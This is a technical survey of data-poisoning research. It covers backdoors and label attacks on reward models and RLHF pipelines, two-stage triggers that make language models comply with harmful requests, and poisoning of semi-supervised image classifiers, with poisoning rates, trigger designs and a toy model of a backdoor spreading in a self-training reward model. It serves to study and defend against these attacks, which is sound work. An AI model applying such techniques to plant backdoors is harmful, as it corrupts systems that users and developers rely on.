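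The lowest poisoning rate comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker wants to promote one target response. The researchers chose the lowest-scoring response in a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs as the target and flipped labels on pairs whose losing response resembled it. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, had a 100% success rate, meaning that the reward model scored the target at least as high as the responses they compared it with. In another test, with a randomly chosen target, flipping 1% of the labels increased how often the policy picked the target from less than 1% of the time to 93%.

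The dataset made this attack easier. It contains a fairly small set of prompts and responses, so many of the losing responses were close to the target. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost. They also attacked reward models for simulated robots, where the best attack succeeded about 90% of the time on one task with 10% of labels flipped, and just over 50% on two others.

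### Honest labels on misleading content

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed that clean-label poisoning can corrupt a reward model. Their attack, BadReward, targets text-to-image models. The attacker submits a prompt with two images, and honest annotators decide which is better.

The attack exploits how developers build these reward models. An encoder, a network that stays fixed during reward-model training, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. A small trainable network then computes a score from the features. Two images with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same score, even if they look quite different to a person.

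Suppose the attacker wants prompts about fruit to produce strawberries. The attacker makes a good picture of other fruit, $x_b$, a picture of strawberries, $x_t$, and a poor picture of other fruit. A computer search then adjusts the good picture until its features come close to those of the strawberries:

$$\min_x \|g(x) - g(x_t)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_b\|_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}$$

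Here $g$ is the encoder, and the constraint lets each colour value change by at most about 3% of the full range. The adjusted picture still looks like the original fruit, so an annotator who compares it with the poor picture honestly prefers it. But the reward model works only from the features, which are close to those of a picture of strawberries. Training on this comparison therefore raises the score of strawberries too, almost as if the strawberry picture had been falsely labelled the winner.

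Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of a dataset of about 45,000 preference pairs, testing six goals and two kinds of reward model. The poisoned models preferred images with the attacker's chosen content in 88% to 100% of test pairs. For traffic accidents, clean reward models preferred bloody images in 8% and 26% of pairs, and poisoned ones did in 90% and 98%. In a small blind study, annotators preferred the adjusted image in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged only one image as odd.

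The image generator then drew the chosen content in up to 97% of images for prompts with the trigger. The attack failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat anime style, which appeared in only 2% of images after reinforcement learning. The clean generator had drawn no such cats in 256 attempts, and Duan and colleagues think the style was probably too rare for the corrupted reward model to reinforce.

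The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, which is realistic when developers use public ones such as CLIP. It is less clear how the method would transfer to text. Changes to an image can be too small to see, but a changed word is always visible. Developers also often retrain the whole language model when they build a text reward model, so the features change during training. Reward models that train a thin layer on a frozen language model, as PerSPL does, are closer to the experiment's setup.

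### Prompts alone

In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) left the attacker with nothing but prompts. The reward model is already trained, and the attacker never touches its data. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, policy training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{prompts}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

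The attacker cannot change the reward $r$, but can change the prompts $x$ over which training averages it. This is enough to cause harm if the reward model already makes mistakes. The reward models in the experiment were ready-made classifiers that scored text for being non-toxic or positive, and they gave high scores to some toxic sentences. Chen and colleagues looked for prompts that made GPT-2, a small public model, produce such sentences, and added a politician's name as the trigger. When the policy answers one of these prompts with a toxic sentence, the reward model scores it highly, and training makes similar answers more likely. The planted prompts, which always contain the trigger, repeatedly lead the policy to a mistake it might otherwise have seldom come across.

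The researchers planted 40 of the 4,000 prompts, or 1%. They estimate that two to ten ordinary users could supply enough prompts to reach that rate, based on the average user's contribution to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model. In the strongest result, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average toxicity score was 0.078 without the politician's name and 0.254 with it. The score more than tripled (an increase of 226.9%), although the paper's abstract describes it as up to two times higher. In a model that wasn't attacked, the name made little difference (0.079 without it and 0.074 with it).

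That result needed prompts the researchers had optimised by computer. Prompts they had only selected raised toxicity by 26.5% at the same rate. The reward models were also small classifiers of toxicity and sentiment, and a modern reward model trained on preferences may have fewer mistakes of this kind to exploit. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can get the model itself to produce the wrong judgement, as in attacks on semi-supervised classifiers and majority-vote training.

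### Poisoning two stages with one trigger

An attacker with a little access to several datasets may do better than one with more access to a single dataset. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the examples that a model first learns to imitate and the preference pairs used afterwards. The imitation data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 90 of these (2%) with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger phrase made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the phrase.

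Clean preference training then reduced compliance to nearly zero. Poisoning only the reward model's preference data, at 5% of pairs, had almost no effect on the policy. But when the researchers poisoned both the imitation and preference data with the same trigger, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning in all but the smallest of four models. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the first backdoor without removing it. The combination probably works because the imitation stage teaches the policy to write harmful answers, and the poisoned reward model then rewards them instead of penalising them.

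With DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a 92.8% success rate, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. These are equal budgets in the paper, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If the preference data had about 42,500 pairs, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the combined attack used about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on the pairs alone used about 640.

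The failure of reward-model poisoning on its own is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's result. They corrupted a policy at a 5% poisoning rate using the same Anthropic data, but they had also trained the policy to imitate poisoned examples before reinforcement learning. They state that the attack works without this step, but Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest the step may have helped.

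The combined attack also has limits. When two attackers used different triggers, the poison from the later stage dominated, so they gained little from each other. A round of DPO on clean data between imitation and reinforcement learning largely suppressed the first backdoor, and a poisoned reward model could not bring it back.

### Comparing the rates

The table lists the main attacks, roughly from the most control over the data to the least, with the two-stage attack at the end.

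| Attack | What the attacker controls | Poisoning rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Responses and labels; imitation examples | 1% of 349,000 pairs, or 4.6% of 44,000 | Policy mentions the target as intended in 18 of 24 cases |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5% of 42,500 pairs for the reward model; 5% for the policy | Trigger leads to harmful answers |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 10% of 2,000 rated responses | Model chooses a false statement 51–65% of the time, up from 5% |
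| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Labels | 5% of 330,000 pairs | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | 0.3% of 30,000 pairs for the reward model; 1% for the policy | Reward model promotes one response; policy picks it 93% of the time |
| Duan and colleagues | Prompts and images, with a copy of the encoder | 2% of 45,000 pairs | Chosen content in up to 97% of triggered images |
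| Chen and colleagues | Prompts | 1% of 4,000 prompts | Toxicity score of 0.254 with the trigger, 0.078 without |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Imitation examples and preference labels | 0.5% of 4,500 refusals and 1% of the preference pairs | With DPO, model complies with every triggered harmful request |

Comparing these rates does not show which attacks are harder, partly because the datasets differ so much in size. The attacks also differ in their goals, since promoting a single response is a much narrower task than making a model obey any harmful request that contains a trigger. The success rates need different baselines too. If two policies wrote equally long answers on average, each would be longer on roughly half of the prompts, so RankPoison's 73.1% is less dramatic than it would be against a baseline of zero.

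It is also unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered most. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, their model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Rando and Tramèr took the opposite view, because two training passes at a 3% rate had less effect than one pass at 5%. The two results do not directly conflict, because a second pass only repeats the same examples, and Hillel and colleagues' model learned from votes without a separate reward model. If the number matters more, the 2,100 pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's policy might be enough to attack a large company's model, even though they would be far less than 5% of its preference data.

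## How can unlabeled examples teach a classifier a wrong label?

A reasonably good model that labels its own training pool will label most planted examples correctly. Researchers have found two attacks that work despite this, both on image classifiers. In one, a chain of intermediate images leads the model to mislabel a single image that the attacker chose. In the other, the model labels the planted images correctly, and those correct labels create a backdoor.

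### How a classifier labels its own images

Both attacks target semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. FixMatch, the method used in most of the experiments, can reach about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labeled images and 50,000 unlabeled ones. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds, horses and ships.

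Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how FixMatch uses an unlabeled image $u$. It makes a mildly altered copy, $T_w(u)$, by flipping or cropping the image, and a strongly altered copy, $T_s(u)$, which can look very different from the original. The classifier $f$ predicts a class for the mild copy. If its confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the prediction becomes the pseudo-label $\hat{y}$, and training pushes the classifier to give the strong copy the same label:

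$$\text{loss}(u) = \mathbf{1}\big[\max f(T_w(u)) > \tau\big] \cdot H\big(\hat{y},\, f(T_s(u))\big)$$

The first factor is 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The second, $H$, is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the pseudo-label a low probability. UDA, a similar method, uses a threshold of 0.95. MixMatch averages its predictions over several altered copies of each example and sharpens the result instead of applying a threshold.

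These methods produce new pseudo-labels throughout training, so each update trains the classifier on its own current predictions. According to *C-Score* (2026), a paper on contaminated unlabeled data, such methods assume that confident predictions are correct. The chain attack exploits this assumption by making the classifier confident in wrong predictions.

### A chain of images

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a dog, $x^*$, as a bird. Adding the photograph to the unlabeled pool achieves nothing, because the classifier will probably label it "dog". Carlini instead took an image $x'$ that already had the label "bird" in the training set, and planted a series of blends between the two:

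$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the bird, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the dog. At $\alpha = 0.25$, each pixel is three-quarters bird and one-quarter dog. Carlini calls the attack interpolation consistency poisoning, and it works as follows:

1. The classifier learns the labeled images, including the bird.
2. A small change to an image usually changes a network's output only slightly, and training on altered copies strengthens this tendency. The blend closest to the bird therefore also comes out as "bird", with growing confidence.
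3. When the confidence is high enough, "bird" becomes that blend's pseudo-label, and the classifier trains on it much as if a person had supplied it.
4. The next blend is very similar to the one before, so it gets the same label, and the process repeats until it reaches the dog.

Carlini checked this account by saving the classifier's predictions throughout one FixMatch run. At first, the classifier gave every planted image about a 10% chance of belonging to each of the ten classes. After ten epochs, or passes through the training data, it had begun to classify the starting image correctly. The label then spread along the chain in order, passing the blend at $\alpha = 0.25$ before reaching the target, whose predicted label began to change at around epoch 80. By the end of training, the classifier gave every image in the chain the attacker's label.

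The spacing of the blends matters because a label can only spread between examples that are close together. Carlini tried eleven ways of distributing the blends, each defined by a density function that sets how many to place near each value of $\alpha$. The table shows four of these distributions, with the number of successes in eight FixMatch runs on CIFAR-10.

| Density at $\alpha$ | Where the blends concentrate | 0.1% of unlabeled images poisoned | 0.2% | 0.5% |
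|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1-\alpha)^2$ | Heavily near the labeled image | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| $\alpha$ | Near the target | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| $1$ | Evenly | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| $1.5-\alpha$ | Moderately near the labeled image | 7 | 8 | 8 |

A poisoning rate of 0.1% allows about 50 planted images on CIFAR-10. With the density in the first row, only one blend in a thousand falls in the last tenth of the path, so a chain of 50 will probably have none there apart from the target. This fits Carlini's observation that the label spread to about $\alpha = 0.9$ and stopped. With the density in the second row, the label usually failed to spread beyond the labeled image, but whenever it passed $\alpha = 0.25$ it reached the target. The most successful density puts three times as many blends near the labeled image as near the target, and still leaves two or three of the 50 in the last tenth.

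### How often the chain works

Carlini tested the attack on two more datasets. SVHN contains about 600,000 photographs of house numbers. STL-10 has 1,000 labeled images and 100,000 unlabeled ones from a slightly different source, which makes it the most realistic of the three. The table shows in how many of eight runs the classifier gave the target image the attacker's label. The percentages are shares of the unlabeled data.

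| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and in 91% at 0.5%. The classifiers kept their usual accuracy on other images. For comparison, Carlini cites a leading clean-label attack on fully supervised classifiers that needed to poison 1% of the labeled data for the same goal.

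Eight runs are too few to estimate the success rate in any single cell of the table precisely. Seven successes in eight runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The overall averages are more reliable, but the runs reuse the same randomly chosen images, so they are not fully independent. Carlini could hardly have done many more runs, since one FixMatch run took 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10.

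The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of images. In a larger experiment, Carlini trained 1,600 FixMatch models on CIFAR-10, one for every pairing of 40 starting images with 40 targets. To save time, he used half the unlabeled data and trained for a quarter as long, which reduced the success rate to 51%. Attacks aiming for labels such as "bird" or "cat" succeeded about 85% of the time, while those aiming for "horse" succeeded 25% of the time. Some starting images could poison almost any target and others hardly any. Carlini could not explain the differences, and the only way he knew to identify a good starting image was to train models with it.

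### What the attacker needs to know

The standard attack starts from an image the attacker knows is in the labeled set. Without such an image, the attacker can try starting from any picture of a bird, but then nothing fixes the label at that end of the chain. Carlini found that the bird and the dog still ended up with the same label, but it was usually neither "bird" nor "dog". By chance, a blended image in the middle of the chain had passed the confidence threshold for a third class, and that class's label had spread in both directions.

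Carlini linked the starting image to other images with extra chains to steady it. The attack then gave the target the intended label in 24 of 48 runs at a poisoning rate of 1%, and in 17 of 48 at 0.5%. The target got a wrong label in every run. An attacker who only wants an image misclassified therefore needs to know much less than one who wants a particular label.

Developers often start from an existing model instead of training from scratch, and usually do so for reward models. If the attacker has that model's weights, they can also search for an image very close to the target that the model already misclassifies in the desired way, and then build a much shorter chain. This succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 0.1% of the unlabeled data poisoned. Carlini calls it more effective than the standard attack, though ten trials are too few to distinguish its success rate from the earlier 7 of 8.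 Its advantage in speed is clearer, since the model began misclassifying the target soon after training resumed.

Blends of two photographs look odd, and a person skimming the pool might notice them, so Carlini also built a chain with an image generator, which can produce more natural intermediate pictures. This attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at a poisoning rate of 1%. Dividing the planted images among several chains worked less well than putting them all in one, and giving the attacker one correctly labeled poisoned example did not help. Carlini also found that planted images can be detected by how the model's predictions for them change during training, which became the basis of a defence.

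Carlini describes the attack as the first to poison the unlabeled data of semi-supervised learning, but *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) described such an attack a few months earlier. That attack targeted federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Why the first backdoors failed

A backdoor is more ambitious than changing the label of one image, because it has to work on any image that carries the trigger. An early attempt called DeHiB took images from every class and added small computed changes, known as adversarial perturbations, that made a classifier predict the attacker's target class. It then added a trigger to each image. This was meant to make the classifier give all of the images the target class as a pseudo-label and so learn to associate the trigger with that class.

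Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, found that this hardly worked. They planted 100 DeHiB images in CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training data. When the attacker had access to the labeled data, the classifier assigned 11% to 36% of triggered test images from other classes to the target class, depending on the training method. Without that access, the rate was about 1%.

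This happens because these methods train on altered copies of the images, and random cropping or a change of colour can destroy the effect of an adversarial perturbation. The classifier then labels the dog and the ship correctly. The trigger therefore appears with several different labels and does not help predict any of them, so the classifier learns to ignore it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that every planted image should come from the target class. To make the classifier label any image containing the trigger as "horse", for example, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of horses. Early in training, the classifier learns from the clean labeled images what horses look like and gives the planted pictures the correct pseudo-label. It then trains on many pictures that have both the label "horse" and the trigger. Because the trigger is a fixed pattern, it is easier to learn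 than the varied appearance of real horses, and the classifier comes to rely on it. Since every pseudo-label is correct, the attack is a form of clean-label poisoning in which the model assigns the labels.

Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, tested this rule with a different trigger, a faint pattern that a neural network generates for each image. They planted 500 images in CIFAR-10 and trained with FixMatch. The attack succeeded on 97.1% of triggered test images when the planted images came from the target class, but on 8.8% when they came from several classes, slightly below the 10% that random guessing would give.

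### How well backdoors work

In the conference version of their paper, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) used a faint grid over the whole image as the trigger. Their attacker knows the classification task and the training method, but has no access to the training data or the network's design. The table shows the percentage of test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class when the grid was present. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training data, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1%. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

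| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 51.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| UDA | 81.5 | 95.5 | 57.1 | – |
| FixMatch | 88.1 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | – |

The success rate was above 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations. Accuracy on ordinary images either fell by less than 1.5 percentage points or rose. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%, perhaps because the grid was an extra signal of which pictures belonged together.

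This attack worked best when planted images made up 0.2% to 0.4% of the training data. Below that range, almost all the planted images got the right pseudo-label, but there were too few to establish the backdoor. Above it, some got other labels, which weakened the link between the grid and the target class.

Connor and Emanuele looked more closely at how pseudo-labels affect a backdoor. They planted 500 pictures from the target class in CIFAR-10 (1% of the training data), with small patterns in the four corners as the trigger. In some experiments they first perturbed the pictures to make them harder to recognise. They compared FixMatch, using 250 labeled images, with ordinary supervised training, in which each planted picture had a fixed, correct label. They averaged the results over five target classes.

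| Change to the planted pictures, apart from the trigger | Success with supervised training | Success with FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 73.7% |
| Moderate (each colour value changes by at most 8/255) | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Strong | Higher still | The attack fails |

Planting unlabeled pictures thus worked better than planting correctly labeled ones, as long as the perturbation was not too strong. In supervised training, the label stays the same however strange a picture looks, so pictures that are harder to recognise make the network rely more on the trigger. In FixMatch, a picture that is too hard to recognise gets a wrong pseudo-label, and the attack starts to fail the way DeHiB does.

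The timing also differed. The backdoor grew gradually in supervised training, but in FixMatch it stayed weak for thousands of steps and then strengthened suddenly. Connor and Emanuele suggest that a weak backdoor first forms from the pictures the classifier recognises easily. In their account, the trigger then begins to shift the pseudo-labels of harder pictures to the target class, including some that the classifier had confidently put in other classes. Training on those labels strengthens the backdoor further.

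A few confusing pictures can therefore help the attacker. Replacing 25 of the 500 moderately perturbed pictures with strongly perturbed ones made the attack slightly more effective, but replacing 125 made it fail. Success depends on a balance the attacker cannot observe from outside, because the pseudo-labels change as the model trains.

The studies disagree about how to design the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that it should cover the whole image in a repeating pattern, so that enough of it survives when training crops the image or blanks out a patch. A trigger made of small squares succeeded on only about 10% of test images in their FixMatch experiments. But Connor and Emanuele's trigger covered only the corners, and Feng and Li's varied from image to image. Both studies planted five times as many images, which may explain part of the difference. Shejwalkar and colleagues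 acknowledge that their rules might need to change for other training methods or attackers. The rule about the target class has better support, because Feng and Li isolated its effect.

### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini argues that better semi-supervised methods are more vulnerable, and that progress in training will therefore make the problem worse. He compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 labeled images and a poisoning rate of 0.2%. The chain attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. It rarely worked against the four older methods, whose accuracy was about 60%. Carlini could not make the older methods more accurate, so he used smaller networks and shorter training to reduce the newer methods' accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The attack's success rate fell too.

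A plausible reason for the connection is that a good semi-supervised method spreads a few labels to many similar images, and the chain attack depends on this ability. Carlini also considers whether he unintentionally tuned the attack to the newer methods by developing it mainly on them, but he thinks this is unlikely because the attack is so simple.

The claim applies to methods that extract more from unlabeled data, not to every accurate model. A classifier can also become more accurate by learning from more labels, which makes it rely less on guessed ones. When Carlini increased the labeled images in CIFAR-10 from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success fell from 5 of 8 runs to 1 against MixMatch and from 5 to 2 against UDA, but stayed at 7 against FixMatch. On SVHN, extra labels made little difference to the attack's success against any of the three.

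Extra labels seem to protect some methods on some data, but even the MixMatch result is uncertain, because two sets of eight runs would differ by that much about 12% of the time by chance. The FixMatch result is more worrying for a defender, since a hundred times as many labels had no visible benefit.

Backdoor experiments offer a separate test of the link with accuracy. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for the three ten-class datasets, all ten classifiers with a clean accuracy above 89% had attack success rates above 80%. Of the five less accurate ones, four had success rates between 50% and 57%, and only MixMatch on STL-10 was easy to attack. This is probably because the attack needs the classifier to label the planted images correctly. CIFAR-100 is an exception, since the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time even though the much harder task kept accuracy to between 71% and 73%.

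Feng and Li's experiments show that the older methods are not inherently safe. With 4,000 labeled images from CIFAR-10, four of them reached 87% to 91% accuracy, and the backdoor worked on 87% to 91% of triggered images. One of the four was Mean Teacher, which Carlini's chain attack never poisoned when Mean Teacher's error rate was about 50%. On SVHN, the same methods were more accurate, at 92% to 94%, but the backdoor worked only 29% to 76% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to risk across datasets.

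An attack's success also depends on which class the attacker wants. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and colleagues' backdoor worked less well for birds and cats, which the classifier recognised only 72% and 65% of the time. Carlini, however, had found "bird" and "cat" among the easiest labels to spread to another image. Perhaps a loosely defined class is easier to extend to an unrelated image but less suitable for a backdoor, which needs dependable labels. If so, a developer cannot rank the classes by risk without knowing which attack to expect.

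### What later work has changed

Later work supports the 0.2% figure for backdoors reasonably well. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) starts from the premise that such an attack can succeed 97% of the time, though that is the best FixMatch result, and the weakest combinations in the original experiments were close to 50%. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested a second trigger, which other researchers had designed for self-supervised learning, where the training data have no labels. At the same poisoning rate, it succeeded 85% to 92% of the time against FixMatch and 76% to 93% against FlexMatch, across four datasets.

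Wang, Geng and colleagues also tested the grid trigger on FixMatch with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, and it succeeded 93.8% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues had reported 88.1% with 100 labeled images, so extra labels do not seem to protect FixMatch from backdoors either. The newer study is only partly a replication, because some of its other figures come from the earlier paper. Its main contribution is a defence that reduced the average success rate of attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%.

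The rule that planted images should come from the target class has an exception. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and Wu (2025) studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the outputs of a larger teacher. They used a teacher that was already trained and had no backdoor. They altered pictures of deer until the teacher classified them as frogs, added a trigger, and kept only the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs. The student trained on these pictures learned to classify any image with the trigger as a frog.

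This is close to DeHiB's original plan. It probably works here because the teacher never changes, so the attacker can check each picture in advance and later training cannot correct the mistake. In most of these experiments, the attacker also gave each planted picture a false label, though Ma and colleagues included a setting in which the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. They think the threat applies to self-training systems that accept outside data for a teacher to label. The attack used more poison than the others. By default, it planted one picture for every deer in the training set, or about a tenth of CIFAR-10, but they report that it still worked with a tenth as many.

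*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models that keep updating themselves on the unlabeled inputs they receive in use, and found them more robust under realistic assumptions than previously believed. Earlier studies had found that planted inputs could damage such models, but some had given the attacker unrealistic advantages, such as access to other users' data. The result shows that measured risk can depend heavily on what researchers let the attacker see. It doesn't contradict the attacks on FixMatch, which require little inside knowledge.

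All of these experiments used images. No one appears to have published a version of the chain attack or the target-class backdoor for a text model that labels its own training data. Carlini expects any smooth path between two examples to work in principle, but sentences are harder to blend than images.

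## Would that attack work on a reward model that labels its own data?

Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on a self-trained reward model or on a self-rewarding language model, which ranks its own responses and trains on the rankings. For now, any answer is an inference from how self-training works. The closest work, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), describes an attack that gradually moves a model away from its users' preferences as the model repeatedly trains on its own outputs. However, that attacker tampers with preference data and so has some control over labels.

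The target-class backdoor is easier to adapt to preference data than the chain of blended images, because it needs only correct pseudo-labels. An attacker would plant pairs in which the better response also contains a marker, a harmless-looking feature such as an unusual turn of phrase. The model would label these pairs correctly, and training on them might teach it to reward the marker.

### A worked example

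Suppose a reward model scores each response as

$$r = 2 \times \text{quality} + w \times \text{marker}$$

where the marker term is 1 if the response carries the marker and 0 if it doesn't. The annotated pairs have taught the model to judge quality but nothing about the marker, so $w = 0$. The model trains on a pseudo-label if its confidence is at least 0.8, which under the Bradley–Terry formula requires a score gap of about 1.39. SSRM's language models read both responses together and produce no separate scores, so this is a simplification.

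An attacker plants a pair in which the better response leads by 1 in quality and carries the marker. The score gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.88, so the pair passes with a true label. Training then reduces the loss on it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(2 + w), \qquad -\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w} = 1 - \sigma(2 + w)$$

At $w = 0$ the second expression equals 0.12, so training on the pair pushes $w$ up. The model already ranks the two responses correctly, but a larger $w$ makes it more confident, which training still rewards.

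If two responses are equally good and only one is marked, the model's confidence is 0.50 at first, and it discards the pair. If $w$ reaches 1.5, the confidence rises to 0.82, and the model keeps the pair and labels the marked response as better. A marked response that is worse by 0.5 then scores $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ more than the unmarked one, so the model prefers the worse response with probability 0.62.

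The table gives the predicted probability that the marked response is better. A pair passes the threshold if this number is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2.

| $w$ | Marked response better by 1 | Equal quality | Marked response worse by 0.5 | Marked response worse by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

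The original planted pairs pull less as $w$ grows. At $w = 1.5$, each one pulls with a strength of 0.03, while an equal-quality pair that the model has just accepted pulls with 0.18, six times as hard. At $w = 2.5$, the model starts to accept pairs in which the marked response is worse by 0.5, so it trains on plainly false labels. The toy model therefore predicts a slow start followed by acceleration. This resembles the sudden late growth that Connor and Emanuele saw in image classifiers. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked a FixMatch run, the planted images got the target label first, and the backdoor's success rate rose later.

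Whether $w$ would get that far in SSRM is uncertain. He and colleagues restart from the same original checkpoint in every round, to avoid overfitting, and train for one pass over the data. The restart erases $w$, and only the pseudo-labels carry over. If the pool held only the two kinds of pair above, $w$ would have to rise past 1.39 within a single pass, because each round would otherwise repeat the one before. Real pools contain quality gaps of every size, so $w$ can rise more easily. If a marked response is better by only 0.3, it passes the filter once $w$ reaches 0.79, and its label helps to raise $w$ further in the next round.

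### How much poison would that be?

Carlini's attack often succeeded with 0.1% of the unlabeled images poisoned. In SSRM's largest experiment, the pool held about 656,000 unlabeled pairs, so the same rate would mean about 656 poisoned pairs.

The confidence threshold would concentrate the planted pairs. In the first round, He and colleagues' Llama model accepted only 51,400 pairs from the pool. If all 656 planted pairs passed, they would make up 1.3% of the accepted pairs and 0.7% of the training set, which also includes the annotated data. By the third round, with 308,000 accepted pairs, they would make up only 0.2% of the training set. An attacker who writes pairs with an obvious winner would have the most influence in the first round, when the filter rejects most of the ordinary data.

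But correct labels poison the model less effectively than false ones. If the marked response were worse by 1 and an annotator falsely chose it, the pair would pull on $w$ with a strength of 0.88 instead of 0.12. The 656 correctly labeled pairs would initially pull about as hard as 89 falsely labeled ones. Rando and Tramèr used 212 false labels to get a reward model to prefer the harmful response slightly more often than not. The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but judging by these numbers, poisoning 0.1% of the pool might do little unless later rounds amplified the effect.

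### What pushes the marker's weight back down

Clean pairs without the marker have no effect on $w$, however many there are, because the marker term is zero for both responses. Clean pairs help only when the worse response happens to carry the marker. If that response's quality is lower by 1, the pair pushes $w$ down with a strength of 0.38 at $w = 1.5$, 13 times the upward pull of a planted pair. About 51 such annotated pairs would be enough to stop 656 planted ones from raising $w$ above 1.5.

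Unlabeled counterexamples are less dependable than annotated ones, which stay in the training set whatever the model predicts. At $w = 0$, the model labels the unlabeled ones correctly with confidence 0.88 and trains on them. Once $w$ passes 0.61, its confidence in those labels drops below the 0.8 threshold, so the filter removes this evidence against the marker just as the marker starts to matter.

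*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that self-training can remove this kind of error from a linear classifier with two kinds of feature. The signal determines the label, while the spurious feature correlates with the label in the annotated data but is unrelated to it in the unlabeled data. Self-training drives the weight on the spurious feature to zero if the starting classifier is fairly accurate and doesn't rely too heavily on that feature, and if the signal separates the examples well, with no sharp divide between a confident majority and a few isolated uncertain cases.

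Without these conditions, the weight on the spurious feature can grow. In one of their counterexamples, the classifier is already right and extremely confident about most of the data, so those examples have almost no effect on training. A small group of uncertain examples then raises the weight. In a preference pool, near-tied pairs with a marker on one side could have the same effect.

An attacker who plants the spurious feature on the better responses also violates the theorem's central assumption, that the feature is unrelated to the right answer in the unlabeled data. The theorem therefore offers reassurance about accidental biases but little about deliberate ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that practitioners self-train on large, diverse datasets to reduce bias. That seems sensible if nobody is tampering with the data, but using more sources also gives outsiders more ways to tamper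 with it.

Regularization, which penalises large weights or excessive confidence, limits $w$ more directly. If training adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} w^2$ to the average loss and planted pairs make up 0.7% of the training set, a $\lambda$ of about 0.00013 would keep $w$ from rising past 1.5 however long the model trained. But a real network has no single weight for the marker, and a preference spread across millions of small weights would probably incur a much smaller penalty.

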